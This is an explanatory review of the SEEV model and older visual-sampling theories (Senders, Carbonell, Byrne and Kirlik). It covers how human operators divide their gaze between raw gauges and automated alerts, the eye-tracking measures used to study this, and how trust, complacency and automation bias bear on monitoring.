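# SEEV and related models of where operators look when displays are automated

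## Monitoring automated displays: the basic terms

SEEV is a model from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. It predicts how someone watching several displays will divide their gaze among them. The letters stand for its four inputs: salience (how strongly a display draws the eye), effort (how much work it takes to look there), expectancy (how often the viewer expects something new) and value (how much the information matters to the job). Researchers have applied it to pilots, drivers and anaesthetists, among others. Many of these people now share the monitoring with automation, so it matters how much they still look at instruments that a machine also monitors.

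### An operator, four gauges and a warning light

Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, built a laboratory version of this situation. Forty participants worked with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, NASA software that simulates flight-deck tasks. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target inside a dotted square. Elsewhere on the screen, four vertical gauges showed the temperature and pressure of two simulated engines. A box above the gauges stayed green while the engines were normal and turned red to warn that a pointer had hit the top or bottom of its scale. Participants also had to keep two fuel tanks topped up.

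The gauges are a raw data channel, a display of the underlying measurements that an operator can use to check the automation's output. The coloured box is an automated cue, meaning an alert, recommendation or status message that the automation produces from those measurements.

In each 20-minute block, the box turned red 40 times, or about once every 30 seconds. A pointer had reached its limit on 28 of those occasions and nothing was wrong on the other 12, so Sato and colleagues describe the system as 70% reliable. After a real warning, the participant had to reset the box and click the gauge at fault; after a false one, the participant had to respond only to the box. One box served all four gauges, so participants had to look at the pointers to answer a warning reliably.

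Between warnings, participants could keep checking the gauges to see trouble coming, or rely on the warning system and stay with the joystick until the light turned red. Relying was fairly safe here because Sato and colleagues left out misses, which are failures that produce no warning. Operators outside the laboratory can rarely count on a warning for every failure, and a green light may only mean that the warning system has failed as well.

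Poor monitoring can contribute to airline accidents. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, cite Turkish Airways 1951 and Asiana 214, whose crews lost track of falling airspeed on the approach to landing. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry group, analysed 18 events in which crews lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. In all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. Poor alerts, bad sensor data and a weak grasp of the autopilot also contributed to events of this kind, so looking at the displays more would not have fully solved the problem.

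### From eye movements to numbers

An eye tracker records a series of gaze positions, and researchers have to decide what counts as a look at a display. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) describes how they did this in an experiment where 33 participants watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The tracker recorded 250 gaze positions per second. The researchers averaged the positions of the two eyes, filled the gaps left by blinks and smoothed the result. They classed any movement faster than 2,000 pixels per second as a saccade, the quick jump the eye makes between resting places. The rests are called fixations, and the researchers set their minimum duration at 40 milliseconds. Each dial was 316 pixels across, and they counted gaze within a 420-pixel square around it as gaze at that dial.

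Such a square is an area of interest, a region of the display or scene for which researchers add up the time spent looking. They base several measures on these areas.

- **Percent dwell time** is the share of total looking time that goes to one area. If a pilot spends 30% of a flight looking at the main flight display, its percent dwell time is 30.
- **Glance rate** is the number of separate visits to an area per second. Several fixations in a row on the same dial count as one glance.
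- **Mean glance duration** is the time spent on an area divided by the number of glances at it.
- **Neglect latency**, a term from Mumaw and Billman, is the time that passes between one look at an area and the next.

Glance rate multiplied by mean glance duration gives the share of time spent looking at an area, so very different looking patterns can produce the same percentage. Suppose one operator looks at an engine gauge 30 times a minute for 0.4 seconds each time, and another looks 6 times a minute for 2 seconds each time. Both spend 12 seconds of every minute on the gauge, a percent dwell time of 20. But the first operator looks away for an average of 1.6 seconds between glances, and the second for 8 seconds. The second operator could easily miss a fault that appears and clears within five seconds.

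Laboratories also differ over what they count. Mumaw and Billman describe percent dwell time as the share of total task time spent in fixations, whereas Eisma and colleagues include every gaze position inside the square, before any sorting into fixations and saccades. These differences probably matter less than where the areas are drawn. Sato and colleagues drew one area around each task's whole display, which put the warning box and the four gauges together, so someone who stared at the box could get the same score as someone who studied the pointers. The score is good enough for measuring how much attention the monitoring task received, but it can't separate looking at the automated cue from checking the raw data.

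Percent dwell time also discards the order of looking. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, recovered some of it by counting transitions, the moves of the gaze from one area to another. They summarised these with entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, in two forms:

Stationary gaze entropy: Hₛ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

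Gaze transition entropy: Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that a gaze leaving area i goes to area j. Two operators who each divide their looking equally among three areas have the same stationary entropy, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. If one always cycles through the areas in the same order, every transition is certain and that operator's transition entropy is 0. If the other chooses at random between the two remaining areas each time, that operator's transition entropy is 1 bit.

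Cui and colleagues applied both formulas to a version of the gauge task with radio messages in place of the fuel tanks. When the joystick task became harder, participants looked around less widely (average stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58) and in a more regular pattern (average transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19). *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measure and reports that participants who rated the automation's performance as more trustworthy tended to have less predictable eye movements.

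### Why gaze is only a proxy for attention

All of these measures describe where the eyes point, but attention can be elsewhere. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which pilots' minds wandered while their eyes stayed on the instruments. A pilot working out a complicated radio instruction may look at a display without taking it in. People can also miss something in plain view when they are busy with something else. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers following the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it.

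The opposite error also occurs, because people pick up information from places they never fixate. Eisma and colleagues tested this by blanking the screen outside a small circle around the point of gaze. Without peripheral vision, participants were much worse at matching their looking to the speed of the dials. They had apparently been using peripheral vision to notice which pointers were moving fast. An eye tracker would have recorded no look at those dials until participants fixated them.

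Operators may look at a display with full attention and still not understand it. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. The experimenters put the autopilot into a mode in which the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the mode display and changed nothing, and many of those who failed to descend were surprised.

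So an eye-tracking record is better evidence that an operator neglected a gauge than that they checked it. An operator who never looks at a gauge probably doesn't know what it shows, unless they picked it up in peripheral vision, but one who does look may still not know. Mumaw and Billman would combine gaze with other evidence, above all whether the pilot takes the right action.

### Trust, reliance, complacency and automation bias

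People often use these four terms interchangeably in everyday speech, and so does some of the research literature. Sato and colleagues follow Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004), in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as not checking the gauges until the box turns red. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance, particularly when the automation is too complicated, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand fully.

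Trust can guide where operators look without determining it. An operator may trust the automation completely and still check the gauges because a procedure requires it. Another may distrust the automation but hardly look at the gauges because the joystick takes all their attention. Earlier experiments with the gauge task found something like this second case. When the joystick task was harder, participants looked at the automated display less and trusted the automation less. Sato and colleagues suggest that participants who looked less saw too little of the automation's behaviour to judge it well. If so, trust and looking affect each other, and a correlation alone can't show which came first.

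For the same reason, trust needs its own measure. Sato and colleagues gave participants two questionnaires after each block, one with 13 items and one with 12. The 13-item questionnaire separates trust in the automation's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Some researchers instead infer trust from gaze. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, describes the usual reasoning that a participant who looks more often at the automation's area must trust it less. This inference may be sensible in some studies, but it cannot test whether trust reduces looking, because using it means assuming that trust does.

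Complacency means monitoring automation less often than some standard requires. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, an overreliance on automation that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The joystick and the gauges compete in this way. Both experts and beginners show complacency, and simple practice does not remove it. Someone with a low percent dwell time on the gauges can be called complacent only if there is a figure for how much looking would have been enough, and researchers dispute how to set that figure.

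Automation bias is the use of an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. It can lead to an error of omission, in which the operator does nothing when a pointer reaches its limit because the box stays green. It can also lead to an error of commission, in which the box turns red for no reason and the operator tries to correct a healthy engine. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. The difference still matters when interpreting gaze data. Complacency is a shortage of monitoring, and an eye tracker can record how often someone looks. Bias can also affect a person who looks at the gauge but follows the box anyway, and the tracker would record that look as a check.

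### Where people look and where they should look

A descriptive model predicts where people look, while a prescriptive model specifies where they should look. If records show that people looked elsewhere, a descriptive model is wrong, but with a prescriptive model, the people may be at fault.

SEEV has been used both to describe where operators look and to prescribe where they should look, which causes some confusion. The full model is descriptive and combines salience, effort, expectancy and value to predict percent dwell time. Researchers can remove salience and effort to get a prescriptive version, called the expected-value version, because neither factor is a good reason for an expert to look somewhere or to avoid it. A flashing light may catch the eye without mattering, and an important display may be tiresome to turn towards. In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*,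 Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) treat the expected-value version as a gold standard. They recorded the gaze of 61 anaesthetists as they put a simulated patient to sleep, and scored each one by how closely their dwell times matched the model's.

The quality of the standard depends on the judgements used to set it. Three domain experts supplied the values for the anaesthesia model, based on the goals of bringing on anaesthesia quickly and safely and keeping the patient's circulation and breathing stable. A different panel could have produced a somewhat different "optimal" scan. Grundgeiger and colleagues note earlier studies in which adding salience and effort did not improve the model's fit to experts. The descriptive and prescriptive versions can therefore give nearly the same numbers for skilled people, so a good fit alone does not show which version a researcher has tested.

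With the gauges and the warning box, the descriptive question is whether people look at the pointers less once they trust the box. Whether they should look less is a separate question, which depends on how often the box fails and how serious a missed failure would be.

The descriptive prediction examined here is that people look less at the raw data behind an automated system as they come to trust it. In the gauge task, higher trust scores on the questionnaires should go with a smaller share of looking time on the four pointers, as long as the joystick task stays equally hard.

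## Why people look more often at instruments that change more often

To tell whether trust has made someone look at a gauge less often, we need to know how often they would look at it otherwise. Early researchers thought this depended mainly on the instrument's importance. In 1950 Paul Fitts and his colleagues reported where 40 pilots looked during landings, and took frequent looks at an instrument as a sign that it mattered to the flight. But they had no record of what the instruments were showing. As Eisma recounts in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021), Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at some instruments often simply because the pointers moved fast.

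John Senders built a model based on how fast instrument pointers move, and he tested it in 1964. SEEV's idea of expectancy comes largely from his work.

### How many looks a moving dial needs

An operator who has just read a dial knows where the pointer is, but the longer they look elsewhere, the further it may have moved. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, treat attention as a way of reducing this uncertainty about the pointer's position, with the operator looking again once the uncertainty passes a critical level. Forgetting has the same effect as movement, because an operator who can't remember a reading has to take it again.

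Uncertainty grows faster for a dial with a higher bandwidth, the rate at which its information changes. For a pointer, bandwidth is the highest frequency in the signal that drives it, in hertz (cycles per second). Senders combined this idea with the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from communications engineering, under which reconstructing a signal of bandwidth W requires at least 2W separate readings per second. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz therefore needs at least one look every second, and one with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz needs at least one every ten seconds.

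Looks also take time. If each look at dial i lasts Dᵢ seconds, the dial takes up this fraction of the operator's time:

Tᵢ = 2Wᵢ × Dᵢ

Senders expected looks to last longer when the operator needed a more precise reading:

Dᵢ = K log₂(Aᵢ/Eᵢ) + C

Here Aᵢ is the typical size of the pointer's swings and Eᵢ is the error the operator can tolerate. K is the time needed to take in one bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving and settling the eye. In his experiments every dial needed the same precision, so he could treat the duration as constant. The share of looks that goes to each dial then depends only on bandwidth:

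pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders’s Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, work through an example with the four bandwidths from Senders's first experiment. With looks of 0.3 seconds, the formulas give these figures:

| Bandwidth (Hz) | Looks needed per second | Share of looks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 13.3% | 9.6% |
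| 0.32 | 0.64 | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| 0.64 | 1.28 | 53.3% | 38.4% |
| Total | 2.40 | 100% | 72.0% |

This operator has 28% of their time to spare. A fifth dial with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz would take another 28.8%, slightly more than they have. Senders wanted designers to be able to make this kind of calculation before building a cockpit.

He did not think people look at dials on a fixed timetable. With several dials, two would often be due at once. He therefore also proposed a version in which the observer picks the next dial at random, with probability pᵢ. The average interval between looks at a dial is then D/pᵢ, or 2.25 seconds for the 0.16 Hz dial. Sometimes the observer picks the same dial twice in a row, and a camera records a single long look. The average recorded look lasts D/(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.32 seconds on the slowest dial and 0.64 seconds on the fastest. So this version predicts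 that people look at faster dials for longer, as well as more often.

Models in which the operator picks instruments at random ignore what the operator saw last time. Senders's conditional models include it. He explained them with the example of someone reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. That person will look up sooner if the infant was near the pool's edge or heading towards it at the last look, or if the infant is generally active.

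Eisma and colleagues give a numerical version with a dial whose bandwidth is 0.48 Hz and whose pointer has a standard deviation of 100° around its centre. The operator last saw the pointer at 70°, and the alarm limit is 100°. The correlation between that reading and the pointer's position τ seconds later is

ρ(τ) = sin(2πWτ) / (2πWτ)

The operator's best estimate of the pointer's position is 70ρ degrees, with a standard deviation of 100√(1 − ρ²) degrees. After 0.1 seconds, the estimate is 68.9° with a standard deviation of 17.3°, which leaves a 3.6% chance that the pointer is past the limit. This chance peaks at about 24% after 0.47 seconds. If the operator had last seen the pointer at 0°, the chance after 0.47 seconds would be only about 8%, and they could more safely go without checking the dial.

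### What Senders's participants did

Five undergraduates watched the four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. They pressed a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit, and a film camera recorded their eyes for a few minutes of each session. The number of looks rose with bandwidth in an almost straight line (r = 0.98):

looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The slope is a little above the 2 that the sampling theorem requires, so these participants looked at every dial somewhat more often than necessary.

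Senders later reported experiments in which five high-school students watched six dials, with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The line was just as straight but much flatter:

looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

The theorem requires 0.06 looks per second at the slowest dial and 0.96 at the fastest. On this line, the students looked at the slowest dial about 0.20 times per second and the fastest about 0.47 times, so they oversampled the slow dials and undersampled the fast ones.

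A plausible explanation is that six dials overloaded the observers, and memory seems a likelier cause than bandwidth. Six readings are harder to remember than four, and Senders thought the two very slow dials added to the burden. Someone who forgets the reading on a slow dial has to look again even though the pointer has hardly moved. Bandwidth can't be the cause because it adds up to 1.20 Hz on both panels, so in Senders's model the six dials need no more looks than the four. Yet the fitted lines imply about 3.1 looks per second across the four dials and only 1.8 across the six.

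People may read a pointer's speed as well as its position. An observer who reads both needs only W looks per second. That would explain a slope of 1, but not a slope of 0.61 or the difference between the two panels. It may help explain how often people look at the slow dials, however. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) point out in *Human Visual Sampling Processes* that some movements are too slow to see. Observers could not use speed on those dials, so they would have to look at them more often than a simple theory predicts.

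Senders and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem in 1966. The sampling theorem applies to someone trying to reconstruct the whole signal, but the participants only had to notice when a pointer went too far. The researchers wrote that looks had followed bandwidth because all the signals had equal power and equal limits. Under those conditions a faster pointer also crosses its limit more often, so the participants may have been following the limit crossings rather than the movement.

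### The cost of missing something and the cost of looking

All of Senders's dials mattered equally, which is rarely true in a cockpit. His collaborator Jaime Carbonell added the cost of missing a signal, using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. An operator can look at only one instrument at a time, so a look at one postpones the looks at all the others. In symbols, the risk that the operator accepts while looking at instrument j is

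Rⱼ(t) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢ Pᵢ(t)

Cᵢ is the cost if instrument i goes past its limit, and Pᵢ(t) is the probability that it does, which grows from the time the operator last looked at it. The operator should look at the instrument with the largest risk, CᵢPᵢ(t), because looking brings that risk back to zero. Suppose an altimeter has a 2% chance of being past its limit, at a cost of 50, and a fuel gauge has a 10% chance, at a cost of 5. The risks are 1.0 and 0.5, so the operator should look at the altimeter even though the fuel gauge is five times as likely to be past its limit.

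Senders and colleagues tested the model on three pilots in a modified Link flight simulator, comparing the model's simulated share of looks at each instrument with the pilots' recorded share. Eisma considers this work a validation of the model but adds that it has received little attention since. Three pilots are too few to show how well the model works for pilots in general.

According to Byrne and Kirlik's *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment* (2004), Thomas Sheridan replaced the penalty for a missed event with a reward for reducing error. An observation has some value when the operator makes it, and each unit of time without a new one brings a loss, so the operator should choose the interval between looks that gives the largest net benefit. This approach suits processes that drift gradually, where a reading becomes less useful well before anything crosses a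 limit.

Tarald Kvålseth's model included the effort of looking. If looking takes more effort, an operator may reasonably accept more uncertainty before doing it. Byrne and Kirlik report Moray's criticism that Kvålseth's participants practised too little to reach their best sampling behaviour. When Eisma reviewed Sheridan's and Kvålseth's models, nobody had tested either with eye tracking. Still, value and effort both became terms in SEEV.

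### Expectation or movement at the edge of vision

For decades, the case for bandwidth rested on Senders's groups of about five people and on film shot at 12 frames per second. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings per second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The result was remarkably close to the original:

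looks per second = 0.20 + 0.64W

The mean duration of a look also rose with bandwidth, as Senders's random model predicts. His own data had been too noisy to show whether it did.

Senders believed that observers had to learn the bandwidths, and gave his participants at least ten hours of training, whereas Eisma's students had only 20 seconds of practice with a single dial. The students improved a little, with the slope rising from 0.61 in their first video to 0.68 in their last. But they were already dividing their looks by bandwidth within the first 15 seconds of a video, when they could hardly have formed firm expectations about six dials.

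The students seemed to be reacting to what the pointers were doing at the time. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45° away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving fast. A normally slow pointer that happened to move quickly got about as much attention as one that was always fast. To react to this movement, the students must have noticed it before they looked at the dial.

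Eisma and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which they blanked the screen outside a small circle around the point of gaze. The circle was big enough to show one dial but not two. Each participant watched seven one-minute videos with the whole screen visible and the same seven through the circle. If learned expectations were directing their gaze, hiding the other dials should have made little difference.

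| Measure | Full view | Other dials hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of looks per second against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Slope of percent dwell time against bandwidth (points per Hz) | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| Threshold crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |

The slope for number of looks fell by about four-fifths when participants could see only one dial. Part of that fall is probably a side effect of the window, because participants made fewer and longer looks when using it. Percent dwell time is a fairer comparison, and its slope fell by about three-fifths. The fitted difference in percent dwell time between the fastest and slowest dials was about 15 percentage points in full view and about 6 points with the other dials hidden.

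So movement in peripheral vision explains much, but not all, of the bandwidth effect in beginners. Part of the rest may come from how participants decided when to leave a dial, since they could stay with a pointer that they saw was close to its threshold. Another part looks like learning, because the dwell-time slope rose between the first and last 15 seconds of a video, from 10.0 to 16.3 points per Hz with the other dials hidden and from 28.4 to 35.7 in full view.

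The experiment also gave participants little chance to learn what to expect from each position. The dials changed places in every video, so what participants learned about a position no longer applied a minute later. A pilot, by contrast, sees the same panel for years. Eisma and colleagues suggest repeating the study with a fixed layout and several hours of practice over days or weeks. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to conclude that experts depend on peripheral movement as much as these participants did.

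The layout also affected how strongly looking depended on a dial's speed. For the 2018 experiment, the researchers ranked the seven layouts by how far the eyes would have to travel to catch every crossing. In the easiest layout, the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel. The slope was 1.00, and students looked at the fastest dial 0.55 times per second and the slowest 0.13 times. In the hardest layout, the fastest dials were in opposite corners and the two slowest were in the middle. The slope was 0.44, and students looked at the fastest dial 0.43 times per second and the slowest 0.25 times. Detection was only slightly lower in the hardest layout, at 48.1% compared with 52.9% in the easiest.

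This fits the idea that people avoid long eye movements, but the slope did not fall steadily as the layouts got harder. The lowest slope, 0.38, came from the third-hardest layout, and the second-hardest had a slope of 0.66. People also tend to look at the middle of a screen whatever is there, which would produce some of the same pattern. The effect appeared again in the later experiment, both with all the dials in view and with the other dials hidden. Either explanation supports putting the instruments that change most often in the middle.

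### When movement is a poor guide to alarms

None of these experiments dealt with the problem that Senders had acknowledged in 1966. In his task, the dial that moved fastest also set off the most alarms, so nobody could tell whether his participants had adapted to the dial's speed or to its alarms. Byrne and Kirlik designed an experiment that separated the two.

They kept Senders's four bandwidths and varied how well bandwidth predicted the number of alarms on each gauge. The intended correlation was 1.0 for one group of participants, as it had been for Senders, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the other groups. Byrne and Kirlik call this correlation ecological validity, meaning how reliably something easy to see indicates what the operator needs to know. A genetic algorithm took around 100 hours of computing time to find signals that met the conditions, and the actual correlations averaged 0.98, 0.75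 and 0.27. In every group, an alarm occurred somewhere on the panel about once every four seconds.

The gauges also differed in value. A correct response within one second earned 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the gauge, and a miss or false alarm lost the same number. A bar on each gauge showed its value. Fifteen students took part, five in each group, for an hour a day over five days. Each was paid $40 for completing 40 five-minute trials, and the best scorer in each group received a $50 bonus. Byrne and Kirlik had planned for 30 participants but had run only half when they wrote their report, so all the results are provisional.

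The group with the perfect correlation scored significantly higher than both others. The 0.25 group may have done better than the 0.75 group, though not significantly (p = 0.12). With practice, the groups earned about 80% of the available points. False alarms fell at a similar rate in all three, so a reliable cue helped by letting people catch more of the real alarms.

To find out what was directing the participants' gaze, Byrne and Kirlik used regression to predict the percent dwell time on each gauge from its bandwidth and its value. They did this for trial 2 and again for trial 34, when average scores were at their highest. The predictors with a statistically significant weight were as follows:

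| Correlation between bandwidth and alarms | Trial 2 | Trial 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bandwidth and value | Bandwidth and value |
| 0.75 | Bandwidth | Bandwidth |
| 0.25 | Bandwidth, weakly | Value |

In the group with the perfect correlation, the weight on bandwidth appeared to increase with practice, while the weight on value stayed about the same. The 0.25 group seems to have learned that movement was nearly useless and turned to the points instead. The 0.75 group kept following movement, and the points had no detectable influence on where they looked, even after four days of practice. Byrne and Kirlik suspect that a cue that is often right is harder to handle than one that is plainly bad, because people keep trying to use it.

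This is a good hypothesis, but the evidence for it is weak. Each regression used 20 data points, the looking times of five people on four gauges. The late regression for the 0.25 group was not significant overall, so the group's apparent switch to value could be noise.

Byrne and Kirlik also compared two models, one that added bandwidth and value with separate weights and one that multiplied them, as SEEV did at the time. The additive model fit better in all six comparisons, including on a measure that penalises extra predictors. Five of the six additive regressions were significant, compared with three of the six multiplicative ones. The sample is small, but few experiments on SEEV have had exact numbers for bandwidth and value, and most have relied on rankings.

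On the last four trials, Byrne and Kirlik changed the correlations without telling the participants. The 1.0 group moved to 0.75, the 0.75 group to 0.25 and the 0.25 group to 1.0. Average scores fell in the first two groups but not in the third, though the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.16) and one participant in the third group scored far below the rest. The third group may have benefited from a more informative panel, or its members may have stopped using movement and so not noticed that it had become reliable.

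The experiment is relevant to any cue that predicts events imperfectly, such as a warning light that is right 70% of the time. If people can learn to discount such a cue, its effect on their gaze will depend on how reliable it has been and how long they have had to learn this. The same caution applies to estimating expectancy from bandwidth, because a pointer that jitters constantly but never leaves its safe range has a high bandwidth and no events. In the engine-gauge task of Sato and colleagues, there were 28 real faults in 20 minutes, or about one per gauge every three minutes. If a pointer wavers several times a minute, its bandwidth gives a much higher estimate than its fault rate of how often an operator would expect something new there.

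## The SEEV equation and how to calculate with it

A pilot has several jobs at once and may need the same display for more than one of them. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed SEEV for this kind of work between 2001 and 2003. One of the founding papers, *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology* (Wickens, Goh and colleagues, 2003), describes 12 instrument-rated pilots who flew a simulator while watching for traffic outside and reading back radio messages. The pilots learned about nearby aircraft by listening to a controller, reading a cockpit display, or both.

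Byrne and Kirlik describe SEEV as a combination of older sampling models, such as Senders's and Carbonell's, and task management models, which rank an operator's tasks by priority. Pilots learn their ranking as "aviate, navigate, communicate," which means they first keep the aircraft flying, then work out where it is going, then talk to others about it.

### Adding or multiplying

There are two main versions of the equation. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, add the terms:

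P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the probability that the operator attends to area A. S is the area's salience, EF the effort of looking there, EX the expectancy and V the value. The lower-case letters s, ef, ex and v are weights that set how strongly each property affects the operator's attention. Effort has a minus sign because it makes the operator less likely to look.

The version that Byrne and Kirlik give multiplies expectancy by value:

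P(A) = sS − efEF + (exEX × vV)

Whether expectancy and value are added or multiplied matters most when one of them is zero. During a steady descent, an altimeter changes at a constant rate that the pilot can predict, so Gore and colleagues would give it a bandwidth of zero. If expectancy and value are multiplied, the product is also zero, however important altitude is. If they are added, the altimeter still attracts looks because altitude matters. The additive version also predicts looks at a display that changes constantly but has no value, although the product for that display is zero.

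Multiplying is probably the better choice for working out where an operator ought to look. Carbonell's risk is a similar product, the probability of an event times its cost. Adding may better describe where people actually look, because they look at movement that has little to do with their goals, and the additive version predicted dwell times better in Byrne and Kirlik's small experiment.

Other researchers have published further variants. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, multiply everything except effort, with R for an area's relevance to a task and P for the task's priority:

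P(A) = S × EX × (R × P) − EF

A manual for testing small drones, *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022), divides by effort instead of subtracting it, so doubling the effort halves the score:

scoreᵢ = EXᵢ × Sᵢ × Vᵢ / EFᵢ

shareᵢ = scoreᵢ / Σⱼ scoreⱼ

Every version needs the second line, though authors often leave it out. Until a modeller divides by the total, P(A) is only a score, and in the first three equations it can fall below zero or rise above one. The division also makes each area's share depend on the scores of all the others. In the handbook's sample data for two drones, a red test target scores 0.586 on one operator's screen and 0.600 on the other. The whole-screen totals are 5.746 and 4.784, so the target's share is 10.2% on the first screen and 12.5% on the second. The second total is lower because that screen has no reading for the distance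 ahead and most of its other elements score lower.

### How modellers choose the numbers

Gore and colleagues built SEEV into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person at work so that designers can test a cockpit design before building it. They had to give the modeller a rule for every term in the equation.

| Term | What the modeller enters | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How noticeable an event is, such as an alert appearing | 1 for a change with no increase in brightness, 2 for a change that is also brighter, 3 if it moves as well, 4 if it flashes |
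| Effort | Nothing, because the software knows the layout | Angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90°, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Expectancy | None, low, moderate or high | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1 |
| Value | The importance of each task and the relevance of each area to it | Importance × relevance, added up over all tasks |

In this scheme salience belongs to events, so a display has no salience when it is not showing an alert. Effort depends on where the operator is already looking, so the same gauge can take little effort to check from one display and much more from another. Cassavaugh and colleagues define effort more broadly, to also include the operator's current mental workload.

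Gore and colleagues work through the value term for a pilot who has to avoid a collision, with an importance of 0.8, and hold speed and heading, with an importance of 0.2.

| | Front window | Left window | Main flight display | Navigation display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to avoiding a collision | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance to speed and heading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

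The front window's value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the two tasks became equally important, its value would fall to 0.35 and the main flight display's would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. The relevance figures would stay the same because the displays would still show the same things.

The scales matter when the terms are added together. Suppose the pilot is looking through the front window and every weight is 1 (the angles and expectancies in this example are invented). The left window is 60° away, with moderate expectancy, and scores 0.34 + 0.67 − 0.67 = 0.34. The navigation display is 30° away, with low expectancy, and scores 0.08 + 0.33 − 0.33 = 0.08. The left window is therefore about four times as attractive. If the navigation display then starts flashing to warn of another aircraft, its salience of 4 raises its score to 4.08, far above anything the other terms could produce. Gore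 and colleagues intended roughly this effect, in which a salient event can override the normal scan until the simulated pilot has looked at it and detected it.

### Calculating the expected-value version

The expected-value version has no salience or effort. For each area, the modeller multiplies its bandwidth by its relevance to a task and by the priority of that task, then adds up the results for all the tasks. In symbols, area j has the score

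scoreⱼ = Σₜ Bⱼₜ × Rⱼₜ × Pₜ

where Bⱼₜ is the bandwidth of the information that area j supplies for task t, Rⱼₜ is the area's relevance to that task and Pₜ is the task's priority. Dividing each score by the total gives the predicted percent dwell time.

If an area has the same bandwidth for every task, its score is bandwidth times value. Suppose the four areas in the table have bandwidths of 2, 1, 3 and 1. Their scores are 1.00, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.08, which total 1.66, so the model predicts 60% of looking time for the front window, 20% for the left window, 14% for the main flight display and 5% for the navigation display.

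Measured bandwidths are rare outside the laboratory, and nobody can measure priority with an instrument. Modellers therefore ask experts to put the areas in order, and then use the lowest whole numbers that keep that order. Wickens and colleagues called this the lowest ordinal algorithm. Cassavaugh and colleagues applied it to driving:

| Area | Relevance | Priority | Expectancy | Score | Predicted share |
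|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 82% |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Dashboard | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6% |

Because the ranks are multiplied, three small differences give the road ahead more than 13 times as much looking time as the dashboard. If expectancy were added to value (relevance × priority) rather than multiplied by it, the scores would be 12, 4 and 3, and the road's share would fall to 63%.

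### A manual task, a gauge and an alert panel

A simplified version of the gauge task shows how adding and multiplying compare. An operator has a display for a manual task such as steering, a raw gauge, and a panel that shows an alert when automation detects a problem with whatever the gauge measures. The manual display changes most often and matters most. The panel rarely changes but matters as much as the gauge, because both help the operator catch the same faults. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

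| Area | Expectancy | Value | Product | Share if multiplied | Sum | Share if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual task display | 3 | 3 | 9 | 60% | 6 | 46% |
| Raw gauge | 2 | 2 | 4 | 27% | 4 | 31% |
| Alert panel | 1 | 2 | 2 | 13% | 3 | 23% |

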